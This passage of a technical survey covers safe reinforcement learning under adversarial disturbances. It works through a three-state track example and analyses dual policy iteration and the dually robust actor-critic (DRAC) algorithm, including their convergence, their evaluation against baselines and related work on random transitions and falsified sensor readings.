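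By contrast, the fast-or-slow cart game had no equilibrium with a budget of zero crashes. In its induced game, "fast" is inadmissible even when the adversary isn't shoving, because a shove could crash the cart. The protagonist goes slow, the adversary drags, and neither gains by changing its action.

### A track with three states

Suppose a car can be in the middle of a track (S), at its edge (E) or in the field beside it (F). Once in the field, the car cannot return. At each step the adversary either pushes the car or leaves it alone.

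| State | Margin | Action | Reward | Next state without a push | Next state after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | slow | 5, or 3 if pushed | S | S |
| S | 1 | fast | 10 | S | E |
| E | 0.2 | no choice | 10 | S | F |
| F | −1 | no choice | 8 | F | F |

At E the car is still within the limit, but one push puts it in the field permanently, so the safety value of E is −1. "Fast" is inadmissible at S because it lets a push move the car to E. "Slow" keeps the car in S, where the margin is 1. The safe region is therefore S alone, and "slow" is the only admissible action there.

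With a discount factor of 0.9, going slow forever gives a discounted return of 50 if the adversary never pushes and 30 if it pushes at every step. Inside the region, the adversary can still reduce the agent's reward, but it cannot make the agent break the limit.

A protagonist that maximises only its worst-case reward goes fast. The adversary pushes at S and again at E, and the car ends up in the field, where a reward of 8 per step has a discounted value of 80. Working backwards, E is worth $10 + 0.9 \times 80 = 82$ and S is worth $10 + 0.9 \times 82 = 83.8$. Because this is far more than 30, even a protagonist that foresees the attack perfectly will accept the violation. The reward function in this example is badly designed but plausible, since a car driving across a field would still earn a reward for speed.

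Suppose that cutting across the field is quicker and gives a reward of 12 per step. The value of F is then 120. At E, a push would give the protagonist $10 + 0.9 \times 120 = 118$, while leaving the car alone gives it 100. An adversary whose only objective is to lower the reward therefore never pushes the car into the field. The protagonist goes fast, expects a return of 100, and never experiences the failure in training. An adversary whose objective is to break the limit needs two pushes.

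*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) likewise argues that, in Lagrangian methods, a single adversary that attacks a weighted sum of reward and constraint may not be enough.

In the version where F gives a reward of 12, suppose that each step in F also incurs a penalty $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the adversary still has no reason to push at E. If $\lambda$ is between 2 and about 10.6, the adversary pushes, but the protagonist goes fast anyway because $19 + 8.1(12 - \lambda)$ is more than 30. The protagonist goes slow only if $\lambda$ is larger. The induced game does not require choosing $\lambda$, because a separate safety adversary has already ruled out "fast".

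### Two goals in one objective

Li and colleagues combine both goals in a single problem. If $x_0$ is the starting state, the protagonist solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\Big[V^\pi(x_0)\,\mathbb{1}[x_0 \in \mathcal{R}] + V_h^\pi(x_0)\,\mathbb{1}[x_0 \notin \mathcal{R}]\Big]$$

subject to

$$\min_a Q_h^*(x_t,u_t,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } x_t \in \mathcal{R}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $V^\pi$ is the policy's worst-case discounted reward, and $V_h^\pi$ is its worst-case lowest margin.

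The formula adds rewards to margins, which have different units, but the protagonist cannot trade safety for reward as it could with a weighted objective. A car that starts inside the region stays inside, so its actions outside do not affect its reward. If it starts outside, the worst adversary can force a negative margin. The car may later enter the region, but its margin there is non-negative, so its actions inside cannot change the lowest margin. The policy therefore maximises reward inside the region and the lowest margin outside it. Rescaling the reward does not change the best policy, and neither does changing the probabilities of the starting states, provided that each state has some chance of being the start.

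### Two policies that improve in turn

The designer does not know $\mathcal{R}$ or $Q_h^*$ in advance. *Dual policy iteration*, the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, learns them while it learns the task. It maintains a deterministic safety policy $\pi_h$ and a task policy $\pi$ that may randomise, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the discounted safety values $Q_h^{\pi_h}$ of the current safety policy against the worst adversary.
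2. In every state, switch the safety policy to the action with the highest worst-case safety value. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a chosen number of times, $n$.
3. Compute the worst-case rewards $Q^\pi$ of the current task policy.
4. In states that the safety policy can keep safe, choose the best task policy among the actions that are admissible under $Q_h^{\pi_h}$. In all other states, copy the safety policy.

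Before the first task update, the algorithm checks that some safety value is non-negative, and returns to step 1 if none is.

Randomising would not help the safety policy, because its score depends on the worst trajectory it might produce. Always taking the same one of the actions it might draw in each state removes some trajectories and adds none, so the worst case cannot get worse.

The task policy may need to randomise if both players move at once. Step 4 then solves a linear programme in each safe state:

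$$\max_{\pi(\cdot|x),\,c}\; c \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_u \pi(u|x)\,Q^\pi(x,u,a) \ge c \;\text{ for every } a,$$

where the probabilities are non-negative, add up to 1, and are zero for inadmissible actions. The number $c$ is the reward that the mixture guarantees. In the matching game, it is one half, from a fair coin. A third action that paid 2 against either side would raise $c$ to 2, but if it were inadmissible, the programme would hold its probability at zero.

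On the three-state track, suppose the safety policy starts with "fast" and the safety discount $\gamma_h$ is 0.9. The safety value is −1 at F, $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 = -0.88$ at E, and $0.1 - 0.9 \times 0.88 \approx -0.69$ at S. Going slow once and then fast raises the value at S to $0.1 - 0.9 \times 0.69 \approx -0.52$, so the improvement step switches to "slow". In the next round, "slow" has a value of 1 and "fast" still −0.69. The algorithm has found the safe region, and the task policy must go slow there.

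Without the discount, this first switch might never happen. Going fast now and going fast one step later both end in the field, so both would score −1, and switching would not improve the score. With the discount, a later failure scores slightly better, and in this example repeatedly postponing the failure leads the policy to avoid it altogether.

If the setting $n$ is large, the algorithm finds the whole safe region before the task policy starts to learn, which works well when it stores every value in a table. With neural networks, the safety values may rest on data from states that the task policy seldom visits, so Li and colleagues prefer to train the safety values and the task policy together. Stopping the table version early still leaves a usable controller, because the task policy keeps the machine safe at least throughout the region found so far. The scheme solves the ordinary safe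 reinforcement learning problem if the adversary has no disturbance to choose from.

### Whether the task policy converges

The safety policy never depends on the task policy, so the earlier convergence proof for safety values applies unchanged. The safety policy's values never fall, and the region it can keep safe never shrinks. A finite table has only finitely many deterministic policies, and every round before the optimum raises some value, so the region stops growing after finitely many rounds. From then on, the task policy learns to play a fixed, unconstrained game.

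The task policy's reward may fall while the safe region is still growing. If the policy on the track starts with "fast", its worst-case reward is 83.8. When S joins the safe region, the policy has to switch to "slow" and its reward drops to 30. Li and colleagues prove that each task update raises the worst-case reward or leaves it unchanged throughout the current region, but their proof requires that the region has stopped growing and that the policy already obeys its restrictions. The drop does not harm the final result, because only the last, fixed region matters.

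A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues use two inconsistent orders of moves. Step 3 computes $V^\pi(x) = \sum_u \pi(u|x)\,\min_a Q^\pi(x,u,a)$, which assumes that the adversary sees the protagonist's sampled action before choosing its own, while step 4 assumes that it does not.

An extended matching game shows what can go wrong. It has one safe state and three admissible actions. "Left" and "right" give a reward of 1 if the adversary picks the same side and 0 otherwise, while "wait" always gives 0.4. The game repeats forever with a discount factor of 0.9.

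| Policy | Worth if the adversary sees the action | Worth if both move at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between left and right | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is best under the first rule and tossing the coin is best under the second. Suppose the algorithm starts with "wait", which it evaluates at 4. The linear programme compares a guaranteed 0.5 from the coin with 0.4 from waiting and switches to the coin. The next evaluation gives the coin a value of 0, but the linear programme chooses it again, so the algorithm stays with the coin. The optimal value in the paper's Bellman equation, which uses the first rule, is 4, so the convergence theorem as printed fails in this example.

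Either rule works if the algorithm uses it in both steps. If the adversary sees the action, step 4 only has to find $\max_u \min_a Q^\pi(x,u,a)$ and needs no linear programme. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) notes the same simplification for games in which the players take turns. If both move at once, the minimum in step 3 belongs outside the sum:

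$$[T^\pi V](x) = \min_a \sum_u \pi(u|x)\,\big\{r(x,u,a) + \gamma V(x')\big\}.$$

The new policy maximises this expression using the old value, so the monotonicity argument for the safety policy also applies here, and no update makes the task policy worse in any state. This is the usual form of policy iteration for such games, which *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) describes as fixing a policy, solving for its value, and moving to the minimax policy for that value.

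A common shortcut evaluates both players' strategies from the one-step game against each other, instead of evaluating the protagonist against its worst adversary. The 2023 paper on policy iteration cites examples from 1978 and 1990 showing that this version can diverge. Its improvement step maximises for one player and minimises for the other, so the values need not rise. Dual policy iteration avoids this shortcut and therefore needs only the small correction to the order of moves.

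The mismatch does not affect safety. An action is admissible only if it is safe against every disturbance, so a mixture of admissible actions is safe even if the adversary sees which action the protagonist draws. In the neural version, the network that attacks the reward receives only the state, which is consistent with both players moving at once.

The journal version, published in 2024, keeps the twofold objective and the claim that both policies converge. In the abstract, Li and colleagues say the task policy converges because they turn the safety constraints into state-dependent action sets, and they do not mention the order of moves.

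### Is reward pointless outside the region?

Li and colleagues argue that pursuing reward outside the safe region is pointless because the machine will eventually violate its limits. But a violation is certain only against the worst-case adversary. If nothing pushed the braking cart, a controller could avoid every violation from half of the states that are within the limits but outside the safe region.

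Ignoring reward outside the region may reduce it only slightly. At $x = 1$ and $v = 1.2$, the cart is outside the region and the safety policy brakes at full force. If nothing pushes the cart, it enters the region at $x = 1.44$ with a speed of about 0.75. The braking takes about 90 simulator steps, less than half a time unit, and the task policy can then resume. If a machine can return this quickly, putting safety first delays it briefly in calm conditions. It also gives the best available outcome when conditions are bad.

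The restriction inside the region can reduce the reward much more. If pushes on the three-state track come at random in 1 per cent of steps, going fast is worth almost 100, compared with about 50 for going slow. The car ends up in the field only after pushes in two successive steps, which takes 10,100 steps on average. If the car would merely get muddy there, an expected-cost budget would be a better model. Giving up half the reward for a guarantee makes more sense if a spectator might be standing in the field or if an attacker controls the pushes.

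The safety value is also a crude guide outside the region. Suppose the driver at E could either follow the kerb, where any push sends the car into the field, or steer inwards, where only a push of full strength does. Both actions have a safety value of −1, so the objective ranks them equally, although steering inwards is safer against anything short of the worst attack. The objective also ranks two actions equally if they are equally exposed to every push but one earns more reward. Using reward to break such ties would not reduce worst-case safety.

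A finer measure is the strongest disturbance that the controller can withstand. The cart at $x = 1$ and $v = 1.2$ needs net braking of 0.72 to stop in time, so it can withstand any push up to 0.28. A controller could maximise this limit whenever the cart is outside the region where safety is guaranteed against pushes up to 0.5. It would need safety values for a range of disturbance bounds, such as those from Feng and colleagues' network, which takes the bound as an input.

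### No credit for recovery

The lowest margin is an even worse guide once the machine has violated its limit. Li and colleagues want the controller to return to the safe region as soon as possible, but their objective does not reward this. If a machine has a margin of −1, its lowest margin is −1 whether it returns to 0.5 on the next step or stays at −1 for ever.

The safety discount does not break the tie. For the machine that recovers, the discounted value is

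$$(1-\gamma_h)(-1) + \gamma_h \min\{-1,\, 0.5\} = -1,$$

and the machine that stays put also gets −1. The discount distinguishes an early failure from a late one, but it cannot reward an improvement on the present margin, because the minimum always includes that margin.

Staying in violation can even score higher under this objective than recovering. Suppose a fallen robot with a margin of −1 has to tip further, to −1.01, before it can stand up. Standing up scores −1.01 and lying still scores −1, so the optimal policy is to lie still.

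Adding up the violations would fix this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total violation $\sum_t \gamma^t \max\{0, -h(x_t)\}$ is 10 if the robot lies still and about 1.9 if it dips to −1.01 for one step and then stands. But the sum can also favour a brief, deep violation over a long, shallow one. Dipping to −3 for one step would give a total of 3.7, still less than 10. The sum is reasonable for a motor that is slowly overheating, because time above the limit matters. In a collision, depth may matter more, and a dip to −3 could destroy the machine.

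Another option is to rank the goals, first keeping the lowest margin as high as possible and then returning to the region as quickly as possible. This breaks the tie in the first example, but it would still leave the robot on the floor, because the first goal rules out the dip to −1.01. A designer would have to allow a small extra violation for the robot to recover.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) studies a game in which two robots, or two teams, compete at a task, and a player loses immediately if it breaks a safety constraint. Under the paper's assumptions, this is a zero-sum game with a well-defined value. A policy's *exploitability* is the gap between that value and the policy's worst-case payoff. It measures how much a well-prepared opponent can gain from the policy's weaknesses.

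On the three-state track, ending play at F would make "fast" worth $10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$, so "slow" would win with 30 even without a penalty. But if the reward for "slow" were only 1 per step, "slow" would be worth 10, and the penalty for losing would have to exceed about 11 to deter the protagonist from going fast. A finite penalty protects the limit only if it is large enough compared with the rewards, whereas restricting the protagonist to admissible actions protects it whatever the rewards are. Ending play also suits a contest or an irreversible crash better than a robot that can get up again.

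### Random transitions and a fixed number of steps

Li and colleagues' model has deterministic dynamics. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) defines a safe zero-sum game with random transitions, in which both players move at once and each episode lasts $L$ steps. A state is unsafe if its cost $c(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The players do not know the costs or the transition probabilities in advance, and they observe each cost with noise.

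The safe region shrinks as the number of remaining steps grows. The recursion works backwards from $D_L$, the set of unsafe states. Each $D_t$ contains $D_{t+1}$ and every state in which, for each action, some disturbance gives a positive probability of moving into $D_{t+1}$. An action at step $t$ is safe if no disturbance can cause a move into $D_{t+1}$. Safety must therefore hold for every outcome with positive probability, while the reward is still averaged over outcomes.

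This works when each action has a limited set of possible outcomes. If the noise is unbounded, as with a normal distribution, every action has a tiny chance of reaching an unsafe state, so no action counts as safe before the last step. A designer would have to truncate the noise.

The fixed episode length also changes what counts as safe. On the three-state track with episodes of ten steps, $D_{10}$ contains only F, and every earlier set contains E and F. "Fast" is therefore forbidden up to step 8 but allowed at step 9, because a push then takes the car only to E and the episode ends before the next push takes effect. The best policy goes slow for eight steps and fast for two, which guarantees a total undiscounted reward of 44. It may also leave the car at the edge of the track, one push away from failure, and the guarantee does not cover a machine that keeps running after the episode.

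Xiong and colleagues need only one adversary because they set the reward in unsafe states to minus infinity. An adversary that minimises reward would then push the car into the field even if the field would otherwise give a reward of 12 per step. However, this makes all unsafe outcomes equally bad, so where no safe action exists, every action has the same worst-case value and the protagonist may pick any of them.

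In states where no safe policy exists, the version of Xiong and colleagues' algorithm without an adversary maximises reward and ignores the safety cost, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues do. If one action fails with a probability of 0.001 and another is certain to fail but gives slightly more reward, the algorithm takes the second. Both groups agree on what to do inside the safe region. Xiong and colleagues can neglect the other states because they assume that every episode starts from a state where a safe policy exists, so a fully trained policy never enters states where none does.

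The agent does enter unsafe states during training, because the algorithm starts by treating every state and action as safe. After each episode, the algorithm updates its cost estimates, adds the transitions it has seen, recomputes the unsafe sets and solves the game again without the actions that now look unsafe. It counts a state as unsafe only when the evidence is strong. For example, if state F has cost 1, the threshold is 0.5, training lasts 10,000 episodes and the allowed error probability is 1 per cent, the algorithm needs about 120 visits to F before it rules F out.

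The total violation over $T$ episodes grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{X}|\,LT} \;+\; |\mathcal{X}|^2\,|\mathcal{U}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,L^2,$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term comes from noise in the observed costs. The second comes from surprises: each combination of step, state, action, disturbance and next state can catch the protagonist out only once, and each surprise spoils at most one episode. For the three-state track with ten steps, this allows up to 360 surprises and a total violation of 3,600. The average violation per step goes to zero as training continues, but a physical car might not survive the early episodes.

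A learner that starts with no knowledge cannot avoid all violations. Xiong and colleagues prove that, without an adversary, any algorithm whose reward stays reasonably close to the optimum in every case must, in some case, have a total violation that also grows like $\sqrt{|\mathcal{X}|\,LT}$. The tabular version of dual policy iteration avoids this only because it assumes known dynamics and margins, so its violations occur during computation rather than in the environment.

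Xiong and colleagues give a proof for the game with an adversary, but their experiments cover only the versions without one. In one experiment, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 25 states for 20,000 episodes. Their algorithm's reward settled at the best level that a policy without violations can reach, while the expected-cost methods settled on policies that still occasionally broke the limit.

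## Dually robust actor-critic: the neural network version and its tests

Dual policy iteration stores a value for every combination of state, action and disturbance. A table can hold these values for the three-state track, but not for a simulated walker, whose state consists of 17 continuous numbers. Li and colleagues therefore built *dually robust actor-critic* (DRAC), which replaces each table with a neural network and each exact calculation with many small adjustments to the network's weights. Their convergence proof does not cover these approximations, so the case for DRAC depends on experiments.

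### Eight networks

DRAC extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for machines with continuous actions. An *actor* is a network that chooses actions, and a *critic* is a network that estimates how well an action will turn out. SAC stores each of the machine's steps in a memory called the replay buffer and trains its actor and critics on random samples from it. A small bonus for random behaviour keeps the actor exploring. DRAC has four actors, three critics and a network for the Lagrange multiplier.

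| Network | Output | Training goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy $\pi$ | a randomly drawn control action | raise the reward estimate plus a weighted safety estimate |
| Safety policy $\pi_h$ | a control action | raise the safety estimate |
| Performance adversary $\mu$ | a disturbance | lower the reward estimate |
| Safety adversary $\mu_h$ | a disturbance | lower the safety estimate |
| Reward critics $Q_1$, $Q_2$ | discounted future reward | predict it accurately |
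| Safety critic $Q_h$ | lowest future margin | predict it accurately |
| Multiplier $\lambda$ | the weight on safety in each state | rise where the machine is in danger |

The reward critics learn from single recorded steps. If the machine was in state $x$, earned $r$ and moved to $x'$, each critic adjusts its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\,\big\{Q_j(x',u',a') - \alpha \log \pi(u'|x')\big\},$$

where the task policy supplies $u'$ and the performance adversary supplies $a'$. The term with $\alpha$ is the bonus for randomness. The index $j$ is 1 or 2, chosen at random. Ordinary SAC takes the lower of the two estimates because an actor tends to exploit estimates that are too high. In a game, the adversary exploits estimates that are too low, so always taking the lower one would favour it.

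The safety critic does the same with the discounted safety recursion:

$$(1-\gamma_h)\,h(x) + \gamma_h \min\big\{h(x),\; Q_h(x',\,\pi_h(x'),\,\mu_h(x'))\big\}.$$

The exact recursion searches over all controls and disturbances. The neural network version instead uses one control from the safety policy and one disturbance from the safety adversary, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how close these are to the best choices.

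During training, the task policy always controls the machine, and the algorithm picks one of the two adversaries at random to supply the disturbance. The safety critic therefore learns about the states that the task policy visits. In the published pseudocode, the algorithm makes this choice at every step, which can weaken both attacks. If the safety adversary pushes the braking cart towards the wall and the performance adversary pushes it back, their pushes nearly cancel out over a run. The replay buffer may then contain few of the states that a steady push would reach. Using one adversary per run would avoid this.

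### A price on danger in every state

In the exact algorithm, the task policy may use only admissible actions inside the safe region and copies the safety policy outside it. DRAC replaces both rules with a single loss. The task policy changes its weights to reduce the average of

$$\alpha \log \pi(u|x) \;-\; Q_j(x,u,\mu(x)) \;-\; \lambda(x)\,Q_h(x,u,\mu_h(x))$$

over sampled states. The second term is the reward under a performance attack, and the third is the safety value under a safety attack. The multiplier $\lambda(x)$ sets the exchange rate between them in each state.

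The multiplier network has two losses. DRAC counts a state as inside the safe region if the safety critic gives the safety policy's own action a non-negative value there. Inside, the network reduces $\lambda(x)\,Q_h(x,u,\mu_h(x))$, where $u$ comes from the task policy. The multiplier therefore falls where the task policy's action looks safe and rises where it doesn't. Outside, the network reduces $(\lambda(x) - \lambda_{\max})^2$, which pulls the multiplier to a fixed cap. (The pseudocode moves the network's weights in the direction that increases these losses, which would do the opposite. This looks like a misprint.)

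In theory, the multiplier should be infinite outside the safe region so that reward has no influence there, but with a cap, reward keeps some influence. Suppose a walker is tipping over outside the region. Striding on has a predicted reward of 80 and a lowest margin of −0.3, while catching itself has a predicted reward of 60 and a lowest margin of −0.1. The scores are $80 - 0.3\lambda$ and $60 - 0.1\lambda$, so the walker catches itself only if $\lambda$ is above 100. If catching itself improved the margin only to −0.29, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 2,000.

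The strict split has thus become a weighting that the designer has to choose. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the optimal policy of the exact objective, but it makes the necessary cap ten times higher. Setting a very high cap does not solve this, because it also magnifies the safety critic's errors. The multiplier should jump from a low value to the cap at the edge of the region, but a network tends to smooth out the jump. This makes the policy too cautious just inside the edge and not cautious enough just outside it.

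A strict split between reward and safety is also possible with neural networks. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) maximise reward inside the region that the current policy can keep safe and minimise a measure of danger outside it, so they need no weight between the two goals. Their method has no adversary. A later neural version from the same group switches from maximising reward to minimising danger when the estimated danger passes a threshold of 0.1. The danger is the average of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. The threshold avoids the choice of a weight, but it still tolerates some risk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that leads to a certain crash 230 steps later counts as safe, and so does one with a 10 per cent chance of an immediate crash.

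### Two gaps in the safety check

The worst disturbance may depend on the action the task policy proposes, but DRAC's safety adversary receives only the state and trains against the safety policy's action.

DRAC can accept an unsafe action even if its critic is perfectly accurate, because it evaluates the task policy's action with a disturbance chosen against the safety policy's action. Suppose a machine's position must stay between −1 and 1. At each step, the controller moves it by up to 1 in either direction and the adversary by up to 0.5. At position 0, the safety policy stays put. A push to either side is equally bad for it, so the safety adversary may settle on −0.5. If the task policy then proposes to move by 0.8, DRAC evaluates this action with the push of −0.5, which leaves the machine at 0.3, well within the limit. But a push of +0.5 would take it to 1.3. To address this, the adversary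 network could take the proposed action as an input, or the algorithm could compare several disturbances for each action.

The other gap is that the theory requires the task policy to give inadmissible actions zero probability, while DRAC's loss averages the safety value over the actions the policy draws. Safe actions can therefore offset unsafe ones within a single state, which is the same weakness that expected-cost limits have. If 90 per cent of draws have a safety value of 0.1 and 10 per cent have −0.5, the average is 0.04, so the multiplier falls even though one draw in ten is unsafe.

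### SAC-RIS, the simpler version

The group's other paper contains a simpler algorithm, soft actor-critic with robust invariant set (SAC-RIS). It has only a safety adversary, and the reward critics use that adversary's disturbances too. The critics therefore estimate how much reward the task policy can earn while its safety is under attack. On CartPole, a safety attack may push the cart towards its target, so these estimates can be too high for an attack aimed at reducing the reward.

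In that paper, SAC-RIS also has a single multiplier for all states, which Li and colleagues raise or lower according to the average safety value over the sampled states. If nine states have a value of 0.3 and a tenth has −1, the average is 0.17 and the multiplier falls, even though the tenth state is seriously unsafe. DRAC avoids this by using separate multipliers for different states.

They tested SAC-RIS on CartPole and on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. The quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. Its two motor thrusts ranged from −1 to 1, and the adversary could change each by up to 0.5. The comparison included SAC-Lagrangian, which puts a multiplier on expected cost, and Reachable Actor-Critic (RAC), which learns the safe region of an undisturbed machine. Both algorithms assume no disturbance.

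Under attack from SAC-RIS's own adversary, the other two methods broke the limits substantially, while SAC-RIS finished training with no violations and high reward. On CartPole, the other methods also lost reward because the pole fell. Without disturbances, SAC-RIS again had no violations, and its reward was about the same as theirs. Planning for the worst disturbance therefore reduced reward only slightly on these two tasks.

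### DRAC against five other algorithms

Li and colleagues tested DRAC on three simulated machines.

| Machine | State variables | Task | Safety limit | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | reach a target position quickly | pole within 0.2 radians of upright | one force, up to 0.5 |
| RacingCar | 7 | follow the edge of a marked area quickly and accurately | stay between two boundaries | two inputs, up to 0.25 each |
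| Walker2D | 17 | walk far with little effort | torso within 0.25 radians of upright and at a height of 1.0 to 1.8 | six forces on the torso and feet |

The controls in CartPole and RacingCar range from −1 to 1, so the adversary is half as strong as the protagonist in CartPole and a quarter as strong in RacingCar. Li and colleagues do not state a bound for the forces on the walker.

The five baselines differ in how they treat safety and in what they train against. SAC-Rew is SAC with a bonus for staying within the limits. RSAC-Rew adds an adversary that lowers the reward, following Pinto and colleagues. SAC-Lag and RAC are the two baselines from the earlier paper. SAC-RIS here means DRAC without its performance adversary.

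| Algorithm | Safety method | Adversary in training | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Rew | reward bonus | none | heavy violations | heavy violations |
| RSAC-Rew | reward bonus | performance | heavy violations | heavy violations |
| SAC-Lag | expected cost | none | safe | violations |
| RAC | safe region without disturbance | none | safe | violations |
| SAC-RIS | robust safe region | safety | safe | safe |
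| DRAC | robust safe region | both | safe | safe |

Li and colleagues tested each algorithm under three conditions: no disturbance, DRAC's learned safety adversary and DRAC's learned performance adversary. They ran five random seeds and plotted reward and violation during training, with 95 per cent confidence bands. They published no table of numbers, so readers can see which algorithms failed but not precisely by how much. Runs continued after a violation so that no algorithm could learn safety merely because a fall cut off its reward.

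RAC and SAC-RIS both learn a safe region, and the main difference is that SAC-RIS allows for disturbances. Of the two, only SAC-RIS stayed safe under attack, which supports planning for the worst disturbance. SAC-RIS also withstood the performance adversary, which it had not been trained against. The theory predicts this, because an action that is safe against every bounded disturbance is safe whatever the attacker's motive. DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS, so training with the second adversary seems to improve performance without weakening safety.

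RSAC-Rew trained against an attacker but still broke the safety limits when nothing disturbed it, so making its reward robust did not make it safe. A larger bonus might have helped.

DRAC also earned more reward than SAC-Lag and RAC when there was no adversary. The model cannot explain this result, because from any starting state where DRAC stays safe, RAC could in principle learn the same policy, which also stays within the limits when there are no disturbances. A perfectly trained RAC would therefore earn at least as much. The difference must come from how well the networks train, perhaps because disturbances expose DRAC to more varied states.

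None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the rule that reward matters only inside the safe region. A direct test would keep DRAC's adversaries and critics and change only what the task policy maximises outside that region.

### An attacker trained for someone else

The attacks in these tests came from DRAC's own adversary networks. Every disturbance was within the allowed bound, so a rival policy that broke even one safety limit is not robust. An attacker trained against each rival would probably have done even more damage. But the rivals cannot be ranked fairly by the size of their failures, because DRAC's adversaries may suit one policy's weaknesses better than another's.

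DRAC's success against the same attackers is weaker evidence because it trained with them, and Littman's soccer experiment showed how misleading success against a familiar opponent can be. DRAC's safety adversary is further handicapped because it learns to defeat the safety policy, while the tests measure the task policy. Its training therefore doesn't reward it for finding any weakness that only the task policy has.

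Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it. The new adversary can still miss a weakness, so training several from different starting weights is better than training one. ISAACS and MAGICS, two methods for training safety filters, search more extensively for strong adversaries.

Testing every policy with the same fixed forces takes less computation. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) does this for CoDRA, a training method in which the adversary maximises the ratio of the controller's cost to the squared size of the disturbance, so a larger push helps the adversary only if it does enough extra damage to offset its size. The experiments applied set levels of force, including one beyond the range allowed in training, to two balancing machines. On a double pendulum, CoDRA had a lower cost than every rival at every level, and training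 with a persistent random force did not reproduce the advantage. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, which is an easier task. Because every algorithm faces the same forces, none benefits from having trained against the attacker used in the test. But a fixed force cannot react to the machine, so it may be far from the worst case.

Neither kind of test establishes that a learned boundary is correct. In the DRAC experiments, Li and colleagues measured reward and violations during the runs but did not compare the learned safe region with an exact one. RacingCar and Walker2D have too many state variables for such a comparison. In Teoh and colleagues' pursuit game, ISAACS missed most of the unsafe states, so an adversarially learned boundary can be badly wrong.

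### Why a safer policy can learn a worse boundary

DRAC and SAC-RIS learn which states are unsafe by entering them during training. Li and colleagues report considerable safety violations while training SAC-RIS and conclude that training should take place in a simulator. The trained policy then depends on how well the simulator and the disturbance bound describe the real machine.

Violations also become rarer as training succeeds, leaving fewer failures to learn from. The policy's estimate of the danger then gets worse, and the policy may become less safe. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on DRAC, call this the *safety paradox* in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

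Their analysis uses the danger measure $\gamma^N$, averaged over $K$ runs from a state where failure is certain to come eventually. If the number of steps $N$ until failure has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected relative error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{m}}.$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 100$. For a policy that fails after 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the bound is about 9 per cent. For a safer policy that fails after 200 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 80, it is about 490 per cent. A rising upper bound does not prove that the error rises, so much of the argument depends on the experiments.

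Yang and colleagues ran 14 simulated tasks without an adversary. On nearly every task, fewer than 1 per cent of their basic algorithm's stored samples contained violations, and its cost still jumped occasionally at the end of training. They then added a second policy, designed to break the limits while staying close to the first. It collects half of the samples whenever more than 95 per cent of recent states look safe, and the algorithm reweights these samples to correct for their origin. On most tasks, the share of stored samples with violations rose about tenfold. The danger estimates became more accurate on the four tasks where the team compared them, and the late jumps in cost largely disappeared. Of nine algorithms, the new one had the lowest average cost and almost the highest reward.

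DRAC's safety adversary also looks for violations, but it can no longer find any inside the safe region once the task policy has learned to use only admissible actions there. The violation-seeking policy of Yang and colleagues controls the machine itself, so it can still drive into a hazard.

### Disturbances that nobody can name

DRAC needs a list of the disturbances and a bound on each. For a cart, the disturbances are forces. For a robot arm that works from camera images, the disturbance might be the amount of oil on a spatula, which is not in the robot's data.

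*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* deals with machines whose simulator is a neural network trained on recorded images and actions. The network predicts a range of possible next states, and the adversary may replace that prediction with a more pessimistic one that stays close to the original and resembles situations in the training data. Recorded transitions determine how close it must stay. Without these restrictions, the adversary could introduce physically impossible accidents, and the machine would avoid safe actions.

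On a physical arm, a safety system trained in this way reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent. This is a large improvement on a task where nobody could have specified the disturbance, but a 13 per cent failure rate is still far from meeting the safety limit in every run. The protection also depends on the recorded data, which may not contain what an attacker would try.

### False sensor readings

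The constrained game assumes that the protagonist sees the true state. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens to policies with an expected-cost budget when an attacker slightly falsifies the state readings without altering the machine itself.

They call a policy *tempting* if it earns more than the best policy within the budget. Every tempting policy must exceed the budget, since otherwise it would be the best permitted policy. So false readings that raise the reward of an optimal policy also make it unsafe. In the earlier one-decision problem, the best controller takes the risky action 10 per cent of the time and earns 5.5. If false readings raise that share to 30 per cent, the crash rate triples, but the reward rises to 6.5, so an operator who watches only the reward would see an improvement.

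Attacks designed to lower reward, the usual kind in robustness research, did not always make these policies unsafe. Liu and colleagues found that attacks that raise reward were both strong and hard to notice. Training on falsified readings helped the policies stay within their limits under attack.

They also bound the damage from a single false reading. The expected discounted cost rises by at most

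$$2L\epsilon\Big(p_s\,C + \frac{\gamma\, C}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

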